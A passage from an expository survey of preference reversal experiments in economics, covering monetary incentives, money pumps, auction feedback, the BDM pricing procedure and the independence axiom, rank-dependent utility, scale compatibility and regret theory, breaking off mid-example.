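The measures disagree because the real-play group chose the P bet less often, in 36% of cases instead of 49%. Predicted reversals became slightly rarer overall but made up a larger share of those P-bet choices. By the third measure, the usual asymmetry ran the other way. The safest reading is that real money did not remove the inconsistency, since about 35% of all answers were still reversals, predicted or unpredicted.

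Random error is also harder to rule out here than in 1971, when most choices favored the P bet but most prices favored the $ bet. In the real-play group, the $ bet got 64% of the choices and 82% of the higher prices. For this group, Lichtenstein and Slovic's formula gives p(1 − p) ≈ .107, which has a solution because it is below .25. Their error model would reproduce the whole pattern if 12% of true preferences favored the P bet and people erred in 32% of their choices and 8% of their price comparisons.

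That exact fit is weak evidence for the model, which has three adjustable numbers to match three independent shares. The fit also requires people to err four times as often when choosing between two bets as when pricing them separately, and it is hard to see why they would. The model cannot fit the flat-fee answers. The formula puts p at .41 or .59, so people should have priced the P bet higher between 41% and 59% of the time, whatever the error rate, but they did so 26% of the time.

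### Larger stakes and the cost of a mistake

The economists Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel thought that Grether and Plott's bets, with expected values below $4, were too small to motivate anyone. In a 1982 comment, they multiplied the amounts by 100 and replaced dollars with Swiss francs. The francs were play money, but the 84 participants shared 2,000 real francs in proportion to their play winnings, an average of about 24 francs each. Predicted reversals fell to 45% of P-bet choices, from 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. As a share of all answers, they fell only from 29% to 23%.

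Grether and Plott (1982), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, replied to Pommerehne and colleagues that the wording of their comment's conclusions somewhat obscured its contribution. Both sides agreed that reversals occur. Pommerehne and colleagues had found fewer, but predicted reversals still far outnumbered unpredicted ones.

Robert Reilly, another skeptic, talked to participants in an earlier experiment and learned that several had not believed the gains and losses were real. In his own study, also from 1982, he put $4 on each person's desk at the start. Reversals seem to have become less common, although he changed other things at the same time. When he told participants the expected value of each bet, the number of reversals fell significantly but stayed high.

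The economist Glenn Harrison argued in 1994 that even these incentives were tiny. Suppose a bet is worth $3.50 to its owner, who prices it at $5. The false price matters only if the random offer falls between those amounts, which happens about 15% of the time when offers are spread evenly from nothing to $9.99. The owner then misses a gain of 75 cents on average. The mistake therefore costs about 11 cents on average if that decision counts, and about 0.6 cents given the 1 in 18 chance that it does. From Reilly's data, Harrison estimated an average cost of 0.64 cents per decision.

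Nobody can observe the true cost of a pricing error, because that depends on what the bet is worth to its owner. Braga suspects that Harrison treated the price of the P bet as the true value of the $ bet, which gives the smallest error that would explain a reversal. The cost grows with the square of the error, so an error twice as large costs four times as much.

Harrison also tried to raise the cost of mistakes directly. Halving the range of offers made any given mistake twice as expensive, but reversals were about as common as before. When he raised the expected value of the P bet to $1 above that of the $ bet, reversals of both kinds fell from 45% of answers to 10%. However, $1 was 26% to 79% of the $ bet's expected value, and when one bet is that much better, people can price both badly and still rank them correctly.

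The best evidence that real stakes matter comes from payments at different dates. Peter Bohm, an economist, offered finance students and bank employees a choice between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months. When the payments were imaginary, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment valued the later one more, while fewer than 15% of those who chose the later payment valued the earlier one more. When Bohm had 32 of the students bid for real claims worth about $200 each, these rates were 15% and 18%. Familiarity with finance was not enough to prevent frequent reversals, since the people who dealt with imaginary payments had it too. Whether real payments would be enough for people without that familiarity remains open.

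### Paying for inconsistency

Lichtenstein and Slovic had used the money pump to persuade people in interviews, and Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985) used it to take money from participants in an experiment. Participants made Grether and Plott's 18 decisions after hearing that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers. The experimenter then put them through one cycle of trades for each pair of bets on which they had reversed their preference. Someone who chose the P bet but priced it at $3 and the $ bet at $5 lost $2. Everyone then made the 18 decisions again.

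The average number of reversals over the six pairs fell from 2.42 to 1.60 in the group that faced the pump, but only from 1.89 to 1.68 in a group that repeated the task without it. The average gap between the two prices in a reversal shrank in both groups, from $3.27 to $1.77 with the pump and from $4.79 to $3.41 without it. Losing money therefore reduced reversals, but people who had just lost it still reversed in more than a quarter of pairs.

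Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) made the consequences of inconsistent answers clearer. Their 83 participants saw one pair at a time, stated a preference and two "fair" prices, and went through the pump at once if their answers conflicted. They then repeated the process with the same pair until their answers agreed. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair needed an average of 1.7 rounds to become consistent.

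The effect carried over to other pairs. Counting everyone, 29 people reversed on the first pair, 16 on the second and 7 on the third. Of the 40 people who had lost money on either of the first two pairs, only one reversed on the third, compared with 6 of the 43 who had not. Those who had not lost money had been more consistent beforehand, which makes the contrast more impressive.

It is less clear what they had learned. Chu and Chu's participants had no chance of playing any of the bets, so they had no reason to care whether their answers matched what they wanted. The pump works only when answers conflict, and a person can remove the conflict by changing the choice or either price, so false answers protect them as well as true ones if they are consistent.

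Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, summarize later experiments on how widely people apply this lesson. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that people who had faced a money pump also became more consistent about imaginary lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly by putting lower values on the $ bets. Cherry and Shogren (2007) got similar effects just by explaining money pumps with made-up examples. People who had been through the real or imaginary pump also put lower values on long shots outside preference reversal tasks.

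So the effect does carry over to new tasks. But people lowered their prices for long shots in general, which they would not necessarily have done if they had worked out what each bet was worth to them. This suggests they had learned a rule of thumb, which might bring some prices closer to their preferences and push others further away. Loomes and colleagues add that ordinary buyers and sellers seldom encounter a money pump outside a confidence trick, so these experiments provide little evidence about what people learn in everyday markets.

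### Repeated auctions

Auctions provide milder feedback. In a second-price selling auction, each participant owns a bet and submits a sealed asking price. The person with the lowest price sells at the second-lowest price, and the others keep their bets. As in the BDM procedure, participants do best by asking for exactly what the bet is worth to them.

In *Individual valuation, market valuation, and the preference reversal phenomenon*, MacDonald and Huth (1989) ran such auctions repeatedly and compared the opening and closing prices with participants' choices. Opening prices gave results like Grether and Plott's, but the dollar size of the reversals was significantly smaller with closing prices. A smaller gap between the prices would reduce what a money pump could extract, but the prices could still be in the opposite order from participants' choices.

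In Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), participants priced each bet five times in a row, learning the result each time, and then chose between the two bets. One group priced them in second-price auctions with five sellers. Another used an English clock auction, in which the price falls steadily, participants drop out when it gets too low for them, and the last one left sells. A third used the BDM procedure. The table gives the results for participants who played for money, with predicted reversals as a share of P-bet choices and unpredicted reversals as a share of $-bet choices.

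| Pricing method | Predicted: first price | Predicted: fifth price | Unpredicted: first price | Unpredicted: fifth price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 75.0% | 27.8% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| English clock auction | 62.1% | 31.0% | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| BDM procedure | 72.7% | 40.0% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

In the second-price auction, the usual asymmetry had disappeared by the fifth round. Repetition alone does not seem to explain this, since the asymmetry persisted through five rounds of the BDM procedure. Plott thought the result supported his hypothesis that people have stable preferences, which they discover through practice in markets.

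Participants in the second-price auction made 60 choices. Their first prices conflicted with 29 of these choices and their fifth prices with 18, so 30% were still inconsistent at the end. Predicted reversals fell from 27 to 10, but unpredicted reversals rose from 2 to 8. If participants had been discovering the preferences their choices expressed, both kinds should have become rarer. In the BDM group, the fifth prices conflicted with only 4 of 20 choices, a lower rate than in the auction, but the group was very small and all four conflicts were in the predicted direction.

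### Copying the market price

Participants in the auctions might have copied the market price. Suppose five sellers ask $3, $4, $5, $6 and $8 for a $ bet. The market price is the second-lowest, $4, so most sellers who treat it as a hint about the bet's value will lower their asking prices. Asking prices for a P bet with a $4 prize lie much closer together, so copying changes them less. Asking prices for the $ bet would then fall relative to those for the P bet, and predicted reversals would become rarer even if nobody had learned anything about their own preferences. Cox and Grether found that participants' asking prices rose and fell with the market prices they had already seen.

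Braga suggests that the auctions may also have taught participants what it's like to lose on a long shot. Four of the five sellers in each auction had to play their bets, and a typical $ bet loses about two times in three. Under the BDM procedure, a seller would have had to ask $8 to face the same chance of playing. In Cox and Grether's data, the possible loss affected later prices but not the first one.

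Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment that removed the downward pull. They set the market price at the median of the group's bids or asking prices, so that copying would draw high and low prices towards the median without shifting it. The 175 participants traded in groups of five or seven. They went through six rounds of selling and six of buying for each bet, then chose between the bets. The P bet gave an 81% chance of £4 and the $ bet a 19% chance of £18. Nobody played a bet between rounds, so participants saw only prices and whether they had traded.

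| | Predicted reversals | Unpredicted reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals rose slightly in both kinds of auction. The average gap between participants' selling and buying prices for the $ bet fell from £1.46 to £0.53, so they had learned something. People can learn from an auction that haggling is pointless, which brings the two prices together, but they can't tell from the market price of the $ bet that they have valued it too highly compared with the P bet. After six rounds, the average asking price for the $ bet was still £4.14, well above its expected value of £3.42.

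Predicted reversals outnumbered unpredicted ones by 17 to 5 even among people whose asking prices for both bets were close to the market price in the last round. In buying auctions the count was 13 to 3. A market should correct the prices of these participants first, because they set the market price and mistakes are most likely to make them miss a good trade.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2006), in *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies*, tested both explanations for the fall in prices. They found strong evidence that participants lowered their prices after bad outcomes, but little sign that participants copied market prices, which conflicts with the pattern in Cox and Grether's data. A moderate amount of market experience eliminated the usual reversals. With more experience, participants began to reverse in the opposite direction, choosing the $ bet but putting a higher price on the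 P bet. If the market had been helping participants discover a fixed value for each bet, their prices should have stopped moving once those prices agreed with their choices.

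## Whether the pricing procedure measures value at all

Grether and Plott relied on the BDM procedure to get honest prices, and they paid for one randomly drawn decision so that winnings could not build up during the session. Between 1986 and 1988, Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, and Uzi Segal argued that these payment rules could produce reversals. A person might have a single, stable preference order, do as well as possible under the rules, and still put a higher price on the bet they like less. If this explained the reversals, economists could go on assuming that people have one preference order.

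### What an honest price depends on

The usual argument for the BDM procedure is that an honest price does at least as well as a false one at every possible offer. This argument omits a step, because the seller must name a price before seeing the offer and so chooses a gamble over all the offers. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, spell out this step, which uses the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If a person prefers A to B, independence requires them also to prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise, whatever C is.

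If the owner of the $4 ticket in the earlier example asks $3 instead of $4, the result changes only when the offer falls between $3 and $4, and the owner then sells the ticket for less than $4. All other outcomes are the same under both prices, so independence implies that the owner should prefer to ask $4. Braga remarks that apparently no one noticed the role of independence in this argument for over a decade.

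A second axiom, reduction, concerns compound lotteries, which are gambles whose prizes are further gambles. A 50% chance of playing a bet that wins 30% of the time gives a 15% chance of winning overall. Under this axiom, people care only about these overall chances, not the number of stages. Expected utility theory includes both axioms, but by the mid-1980s economists had several theories that kept transitivity and dropped independence.

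### Rank-dependent utility

One of these theories is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982. It lets people give a probability more or less weight than its face value. List a gamble's outcomes from best to worst as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The value of the gamble is

V = π₁·u(x₁) + π₂·u(x₂) + … + πₙ·u(xₙ)

where the decision weight of each outcome is

πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

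The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. It applies to the chance of getting a given outcome or something better, so an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as on its probability. The weights always add up to 1. For a bet that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, the formula becomes

V = w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y)

If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. Any other w breaks the independence axiom, but the preferences stay transitive because every gamble still gets a single number.

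### A seller who should not tell the truth

Consider an imaginary seller, Ann, whose utility is proportional to money. Her weighting function is w(p) = 0.8p for probabilities up to 99%, after which it climbs steeply to 1. She therefore puts a premium on certainty. For any gamble whose worst outcome has at least a 1% chance, the formula simplifies to

V = 0.8 × (average payoff) + 0.2 × (worst payoff)

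Ann can choose between two bets with similar expected values:

- The P bet gives an 88% chance of $5 and otherwise pays nothing. Its average payoff is $4.40, so V = 0.8 × 4.40 + 0.2 × 0 = $3.52.
- The $ bet gives a 30% chance of $20 and a 70% chance of losing $2. Its average payoff is $4.60, so V = 0.8 × 4.60 − 0.2 × 2 = $3.28.

These values are also her certainty equivalents. She chooses the P bet, and if she priced each bet at what it is worth to her, she would also ask more for the P bet.

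Suppose Ann now sells each bet under the BDM procedure, with offers of $0.50, $1.50 and so on up to $7.50, all equally likely. She works out the overall chance of each final payoff and values the procedure with the same formula. If she asks $5 for the $ bet, she keeps the bet and plays it at the five lowest offers, and sells it at the other three. Her average payoff is (5 × 4.60 + 5.50 + 6.50 + 7.50) / 8 = $5.31 and her worst payoff is a loss of $2, so the procedure is worth $3.85 to her.

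| Stated price | Offers that lead to a sale | Worth to Ann when selling the P bet | Worth to Ann when selling the $ bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3.50 and above | $4.07 | $3.73 |
| $4 | $4.50 and above | **$4.16** | $3.84 |
| $5 | $5.50 and above | $4.15 | **$3.85** |
| $6 | $6.50 and above | $4.04 | $3.76 |

Her best prices are $4 for the P bet and $5 for the $ bet. She has chosen the P bet but priced the $ bet higher. This is a predicted reversal, even though she has only one preference order and has made no mistake. An honest price of $3.28 for the $ bet would lead to the same sales as $3 and leave her 12 cents worse off than a price of $5. The advantage of $5 over $4 is only a cent because the offers are so far apart. If the offers rose a cent at a time, her best prices would be about $4.40 and $4.60.

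If someone simply offers Ann $3.50 for the $ bet, she accepts because she then cannot lose $2. Under the BDM procedure, agreeing to sell at $3.50 does not remove that risk, since the offer might be 50 cents and she would then have to play. The possible loss counts against every price in the table, so she might as well name the one with the highest average.

This violates independence, and the same violation can occur when no prices are involved. Ann prefers $3.50 for certain to the $ bet. Suppose she gets one or the other if a coin lands heads, and loses $2 if it lands tails. The coin toss with the $3.50 is worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.40 = $0.20 to her, and the coin toss with the bet is worth 0.8 × 1.30 − 0.40 = $0.64, so she now prefers the bet.

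### Karni and Safra's result

Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, showed that reversals can occur with transitive rank-dependent preferences. Karni and Safra's example used a specific utility function, weighting function and pair of bets to produce the usual kind of reversal, according to Loomes and colleagues' summary.

Karni and Safra also proved that the procedure elicits a person's certainty equivalents if and only if the person's preferences can be represented by a function that is "linear in the probabilities". Expected utility has this property, because raising the chance of a prize by one percentage point adds the same value whether the chance was 10% or 98%. Ann's preferences lack it, because the last percentage point before certainty is worth far more to her than any other.

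The "if" half is the old argument for honest pricing, but the "only if" half was new. It applies to people who have complete, transitive and continuous preferences, prefer more money to less, and reduce compound lotteries. Loomes and colleagues explain that if such a person violates independence, their best BDM prices must rank at least one pair of gambles differently from their preferences. The result does not imply that this happens for every pair, and it does not show how far off the prices will be.

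It also leaves open why reversals mostly go one way. Karni and Safra (1990) later offered a hypothesis about rank-dependent preferences that is consistent with more frequent reversals among people who prefer the P bet, and with a tendency to choose the $ bet more often than the P bet. Grether and Plott's real-play group did choose the $ bet more often, but the subjects in Lichtenstein and Slovic's three 1971 experiments did not.

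### Holt's and Segal's versions

Holt's 1986 version concerns the random draw that decides which question counts for payment. Holt supposed that participants see the whole experiment as one compound lottery and reduce it to the overall probability of each outcome. If they also violate independence, their answer to one question can depend on the other questions.

Ann would behave this way if she treated Grether and Plott's 18 decisions as a single gamble. If her other answers left her a real chance of losing $2, the loss would no longer be a reason to avoid the $ bet. She would then choose it for its higher average payoff, even though she prefers the P bet when nothing else is at stake. Here her choice misrepresents her preference, whereas in the earlier example her price did. Holt suggested that people typically make the opposite error, choosing the P bet when they prefer the $ bet, which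 would produce predicted reversals.

The two accounts are hard to combine. Karni and Safra's account works only if people merge all the possible offers within a pricing task but ignore the other tasks. If Ann merged the tasks too, she would choose the $ bet and price it higher, so there would be no reversal.

Segal (1988), in *Does the Preference Reversal Phenomenon Necessarily Contradict the Independence Axiom?*, gave up the reduction axiom instead. On this account, the seller sees the BDM procedure as a two-stage lottery. The first stage determines whether the offer is below the stated price. If it is, the seller plays the bet. If not, the second stage determines which of the acceptable offers the seller gets. The seller replaces each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent rather than multiplying probabilities across the two stages.

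Ann's example shows how this can distort a price. If she asks $3.28 for the $ bet, she will accept five of the eight offers, $3.50 to $7.50, and a lottery over those five is worth 0.8 × 5.50 + 0.2 × 3.50 = $5.10 to her. If she asks $4, the lowest acceptable offer is $4.50 and the lottery over the remaining four is worth $5.70. If she also values the bet itself at $3.28 and then applies her formula to the first stage, the whole procedure is worth $4.19 to her at the honest price and $4.25 at $4, so again she does better by overstating. Segal constructed an example in which this way of thinking produces a full reversal.

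Whether Segal's theory keeps independence depends partly on how independence is defined. Segal applied the axiom only to lotteries with several stages, where his theory satisfies it. Loomes and colleagues point out that, under the theory, people can still violate independence in the ordinary sense when they evaluate single-stage lotteries.

Keller, Segal and Wang (1993), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and generalized utility theories*, tested the two readings of the BDM procedure and found that a failure of reduction fitted their data better than Karni and Safra's account. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, found no violations of reduction among people who faced only one choice. The two findings need not conflict, because making a single choice is much simpler than naming a price against a range of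 random offers.

### Testing a theory with a tool that assumes it

BDM prices are guaranteed to be certainty equivalents only for people who obey expected utility theory, which experimenters were using the prices to test. A conflict between a price and a choice could come from unstable preferences or from stable preferences that violate the theory's independence axiom.

Neither possibility reconciles the reversals with expected utility theory, because people who obeyed it would state their true values under the BDM procedure and would reverse only by accident. But the objection might preserve the more basic assumption that people have a single transitive preference order, which procedure invariance presupposes. Cox and Epstein (1989), in *Preference Reversals without the Independence Axiom*, accordingly granted that nobody yet knew whether the earlier reversals were inconsistent with theories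 that replace independence.

The difficulty extends beyond reversals, because much of the evidence against independence comes from experiments that pay subjects for one randomly selected decision. Harrison and Swarthout compared payment procedures that require the independence assumption with procedures that do not, and found that the results depended on the procedure. A researcher who fits a rank-dependent model to choices from such an experiment may therefore be assuming that independence holds across decisions while measuring how people violate it within each one.

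The objection does not fully apply to some of the earlier evidence. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first two experiments and in Grether and Plott's flat-fee group, pay did not depend on the answers, so participants could not gain by stating a false price, yet predicted reversals were common. A defender could reply that these participants had no reason to answer carefully, or that they imagined the BDM procedure and answered as if it applied. To settle the matter, experimenters needed to make pay depend on people's prices without using random offers.

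### Paying only for the order of the prices

*Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes a procedure that Cox and Epstein devised. Participants stated a value for each of the two bets in a pair. They then played the bet they had valued more highly, and the experimenters bought the other for a flat fee.

Only the order of the two values matters under this rule. Someone who values the bets at $4 and $5 gets the same result as someone who values them at $1 and $20. There is no random offer, so the seller no longer faces a gamble over gambles, and Karni and Safra's and Segal's explanations do not apply. Ann would in effect be choosing between two bets. The fee would be the same either way, so she would put the higher value on the P bet, just as she chooses it.

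Reversals still occurred. Cox and Epstein report that a substantial proportion of responses violated asymmetry, the axiom that nobody can strictly prefer A to B and also B to A. Asymmetry is weaker than transitivity, since it concerns only two options. Expected utility theory and the generalizations that drop independence all assume asymmetry, and they concluded that their results were inconsistent with all of these theories.

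Their rule, however, offers no reward for stating the right amounts, so the values cannot serve as certainty equivalents. A count of asymmetry violations also includes reversals in both directions, and careless answers would produce some of each. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used another payment rule based only on the order of prices and found predicted reversals significantly more often than unpredicted ones.

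### An experiment without prices

Holt's version survives these changes if the experimenter still draws one task at random from many. Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment to exclude it along with the others. They removed pricing altogether and asked 200 people to choose between pairs of options. The options came in sets of three, and this is one of the sets:

- A gives a 30% chance of £18.
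- B gives a 60% chance of £8.
- C gives £4 for certain.

A resembles a $ bet, B resembles a P bet, and C serves as a price. Someone who chooses B over A, C over B and A over C has chosen in a cycle. They treat A, the long shot, as worth more than £4 and B, the safer bet, as worth less, yet they choose B over A. This is a preference reversal that involves only choices. The opposite cycle corresponds to an unpredicted reversal.

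Each person answered 20 questions and rolled a twenty-sided die to decide which one counted. If Holt is right, a participant treats all 20 questions as one lottery. Going round the circle in either direction gives a 1 in 20 chance each of playing A, B and C, so the two circles are the same lottery. Anyone with transitive preferences over lotteries should be indifferent between them, and both circles should be equally common.

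Across the five sets each person answered, 98 people gave answers that cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the opposite direction, 11 in both, and 72 in neither. The predicted cycle was more common in all ten sets, but the difference was statistically significant in only seven. Participants could look through all the questions first and go back to change their answers, so they could consider the experiment as a whole.

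Loomes and colleagues explain the pattern with regret theory, in which people choose by comparing what each option would give them with what they would miss by rejecting the other. Large differences count disproportionately in these comparisons, so a person can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The experiment is good evidence that something other than the payment scheme can produce inconsistencies of the predicted kind. It does not establish that the same cause produces reversals between prices and choices, since participants named no prices.

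They also cite earlier studies in which most people made the same decision whether or not a random stage came before it. Such people consider each question separately, as the random payment method requires. If they also considered each possible offer separately, the BDM procedure would work for them too, even if they violated independence.

### How experiments decided the question

The philosopher Francesco Guala used this dispute as a case study of how scientists tell a real phenomenon from an artefact, an effect that their own methods create. In *Artefacts in experimental economics*, Guala (2000) writes that until quite recently most economists denied that preference reversals existed and preferred to explain them away as artefacts of the experimental technique. In Guala's view, controlled experiments discredited that explanation.

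The obstacle was what philosophers call Duhem's problem. Nobody can test a hypothesis alone, because every test also relies on assumptions about the equipment. When a result conflicts with the prediction, either the hypothesis or one of those assumptions may be wrong. Here the hypothesis was that people have a single preference order, and the equipment in doubt was the BDM procedure. Guala distinguishes this problem from the claim that scientists' theories influence what they observe, and he considers that claim irrelevant to the case.

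According to Guala, experimental economists responded to the problem by deriving new predictions from the rival explanations and testing them independently. They also used what he calls a no-miracle argument. If several techniques rest on unrelated theories and all give the same result, it would be a remarkable coincidence for each to do so because of a different flaw. Reversals had appeared with unpaid answers, with BDM prices and with payment based on the order of prices. Of these three techniques, only BDM depends on the independence axiom.

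This argument shows that reversals are not merely a product of the BDM procedure, but the procedure may still contribute to them, and some participants may well have priced as Ann does. Guala also stresses that experimenters often want only to find out whether a phenomenon exists or when it occurs, not to prove an explanation of it.

### What random payment requires

Later theory was more favorable to the BDM procedure. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy proved in 2018 that when a method asks a series of questions with two options each and pays out on one question chosen at random, people answer honestly if they satisfy monotonicity, meaning that they never prefer a dominated gamble. The BDM procedure is such a method, and people can satisfy monotonicity without maximizing expected utility.

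The later theorem is consistent with Karni and Safra's "only if" because their result assumes that people reduce compound lotteries, and the later one does not. Ann, who does reduce them, violates monotonicity. She would rather have either $3.50 or $4.50 than play the $ bet, so at every offer an honest price gives her something she likes at least as much as what she would get by asking $5. She still prefers to ask $5, because she merges the offers into one gamble before judging it. If she judged each offer separately, she could keep her unusual attitude to certainty and still state an honest price.

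It therefore matters whether people see a pricing task as many separate decisions or as one large one. Brown and Healy tested this in 2018 by changing only how they presented the questions. Participants answered truthfully when each row appeared on its own screen in random order, but not when the whole list appeared on one screen. Brown and Healy argue that the single list led people to treat the rows as one choice. The answers from the list were still an unbiased estimate of true preferences in that experiment, although Healy warns that the problem might matter in others.

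## Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's search for the cause

Once experiments had shown that payment rules could not account for all the reversals, two main explanations remained. Suppose a participant, Beth, chooses a P bet over a $ bet but prices the P bet at $3.50 and the $ bet at $5. If these prices are her true certainty equivalents, she prefers the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to $3.85, and $3.85 to the P bet, which violates transitivity. If her preferences are transitive, at least one of the prices must be wrong, meaning that it would not match her choices between that bet and a sum of money.

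Beth's answers fit both explanations equally well. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman told the two apart by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sure amount of money.

### Sorting the reversals

Call the sure amount X, and suppose it lies between Beth's two prices, at $3.85. If her prices are right, she should take the $ bet rather than $3.85, and $3.85 rather than the P bet. There are four ways she might actually choose:

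| $ bet or $3.85? | P bet or $3.85? | Cause of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | $3.85 | Intransitive choice |
| $3.85 | $3.85 | Overpricing of the $ bet |
| $ bet | P bet | Underpricing of the P bet |
| $3.85 | P bet | Both pricing errors |

Suppose Beth takes the $3.85 both times. This agrees with her price for the P bet but not with her price for the $ bet, since someone who values the $ bet at $5 should not give it up for $3.85. Her choices rank the $3.85 first, the P bet second and the $ bet third. This order is consistent, so the reversal comes from overpricing the $ bet. If she had kept the $ bet instead of taking the $3.85, her choices would have formed a cycle, and changing her prices would not have removed it.

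The experiment had two large groups of participants. One answered hypothetical questions, and the other had a financial incentive that depended only on the order of their prices. Loomes and colleagues note that the two groups showed no systematic differences.

Li and Loomes (2022) report in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* that overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals that Tversky and colleagues classified, and intransitive choice for no more than 10%. In the remaining quarter or so, people underpriced the P bet, with or without overpricing the $ bet. Tversky and colleagues concluded that the main cause of reversals was a failure of procedure invariance, and that violations of independence, reduction or transitivity could not adequately explain them.

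### Scale compatibility and contingent weighting

Tversky and colleagues attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, the hypothesis that people give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as their response. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so the prize should matter more when people price a bet than when they choose between bets. For example, people might anchor on the amount to win when they set a price. By the same logic, people who answer in probabilities instead of dollars should lean towards the P bet.

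Two years earlier, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had proposed a more general model, contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the response mode. For a gamble that pays an amount a with probability p and otherwise nothing, Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, write the model as

U(p, a) = log p + α·log a

Here α is the weight of the amount relative to the probability. It takes one value when people choose and another when they bid. If two bets have the same expected value, p × a is the same for both, and it helps to rewrite the formula as

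U(p, a) = log(p × a) + (α − 1)·log a

Only the second term differs between the bets, so the bet with the larger prize ranks higher if α is above 1 and lower if α is below 1. A predicted reversal occurs when α is below 1 for choices and above 1 for bids.

Kim and colleagues estimated α from the answers of people who both chose between bets and priced them. The estimates averaged 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for bids. One of their P bets was an 84% chance of $20, and one of their $ bets was a 24% chance of $70. Both have an expected value of $16.80. The table uses p × a^α, which ranks bets in the same order as the formula above.

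| Task | α | P bet | $ bet | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.77 | 0.84 × 20^0.77 = 8.4 | 0.24 × 70^0.77 = 6.3 | P bet |
| Bidding | 1.03 | 0.84 × 20^1.03 = 18.4 | 0.24 × 70^1.03 = 19.1 | $ bet |

The model correctly predicts which bet gets the higher bid but underestimates the gap. Kim and colleagues treated the value in the bidding task as the bid, which gives a gap of about 70 cents between these two bets. When their participants had chosen the P bet, they bid an average of $10.37 more for the $ bet.

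Besides scale compatibility, a prominence effect might also change α. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described this effect, in which people give the most important attribute even more weight when choosing than in other tasks. If most people consider the probability more important, this would push their choices towards the P bet. Kim and colleagues mention that researchers disagree about whether the prominence effect occurs with gambles.

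Anchoring and contingent weighting do not easily explain why so many people seemed to underprice the P bet. The prize of a P bet is also a sum of money, so extra weight on money should raise its price too, though by less than it raises the price of the $ bet. Li and Loomes point this out and cite a 2017 study by Loomes and Pogrebna in which people overpriced both kinds of bet relative to their choices, but overpriced the $ bets much more.

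### Reversals without probabilities

If scale compatibility causes reversals, they should also occur when nothing is uncertain. Tversky and colleagues tested this with payments at different dates, ranging from $1,525 in six months to $3,550 in ten years. Participants chose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. They also stated the smallest amount of immediate cash they would accept in exchange for each payment. Because the cash price is in the same units as a payment's amount but not its delay, people should overprice the larger, later payment.

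Reversals were even more common than with bets. In a typical choice between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 57% of participants chose the earlier payment. The reversal rate was 49%, so most of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. Tversky and colleagues sorted the reversals as before, using immediate payments of $1,250 or $1,350 as X. They attributed about 55% to overpricing the later payment alone and 15% to intransitivity. The other 30% involved underpricing the earlier payment, sometimes together with overpricing the later one.

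Theories about how people distort probabilities or combine lotteries cannot explain these reversals, because the choices involved no lotteries. But all the payments were imaginary, and Bohm's finance students reversed their preferences far less often when they bid for real claims.

### Regret theory

*A Rationale for Preference Reversal* (Loomes and Sugden, 1983) offers regret theory as an explanation that requires no pricing error. In this theory, people compare the two options in every possible state of the world instead of valuing each one separately.

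Suppose option A pays aⱼ in state j, option B pays bⱼ, and state j has probability pⱼ. The function Ψ(aⱼ, bⱼ) measures how strongly the outcomes in that state favor A over B. A person prefers A if

p₁·Ψ(a₁, b₁) + p₂·Ψ(a₂, b₂) + … + pₙ·Ψ(aₙ, bₙ) > 0

Loomes and colleagues place three conditions on Ψ:

- Swapping the two outcomes changes only the sign, so Ψ(x, y) = −Ψ(y, x).
- For sums of money, Ψ(x, y) rises with x.
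- If x > y > z, then Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). One large difference counts for more than the two smaller differences that make it up. Loomes and colleagues call this regret aversion.

If the two sides of the last condition were equal, regret theory would be the same as expected utility theory.

Cubing the difference between the outcomes satisfies all three conditions. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, apply this function to one of the sets of options from the 1991 experiment by Loomes and colleagues. Each participant in that experiment drew a sealed envelope containing a number from 1 to 100, which determined the payoff:

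| Number | A (like a $ bet) | B (like a P bet) | C (sure sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | £10 | £7.50 | £5 |
| 41 to 70 | £3 | £7.50 | £5 |
| 71 to 100 | £3 | £1 | £5 |

With the cubic function, the three comparisons come out as follows:

1. For B against A, the sum is 0.4 × (−2.5)³ + 0.3 × 4.5³ + 0.3 × (−2)³ = 18.7, so the person chooses B. The numbers from 41 to 70 decide it, because there A would pay £4.50 less.
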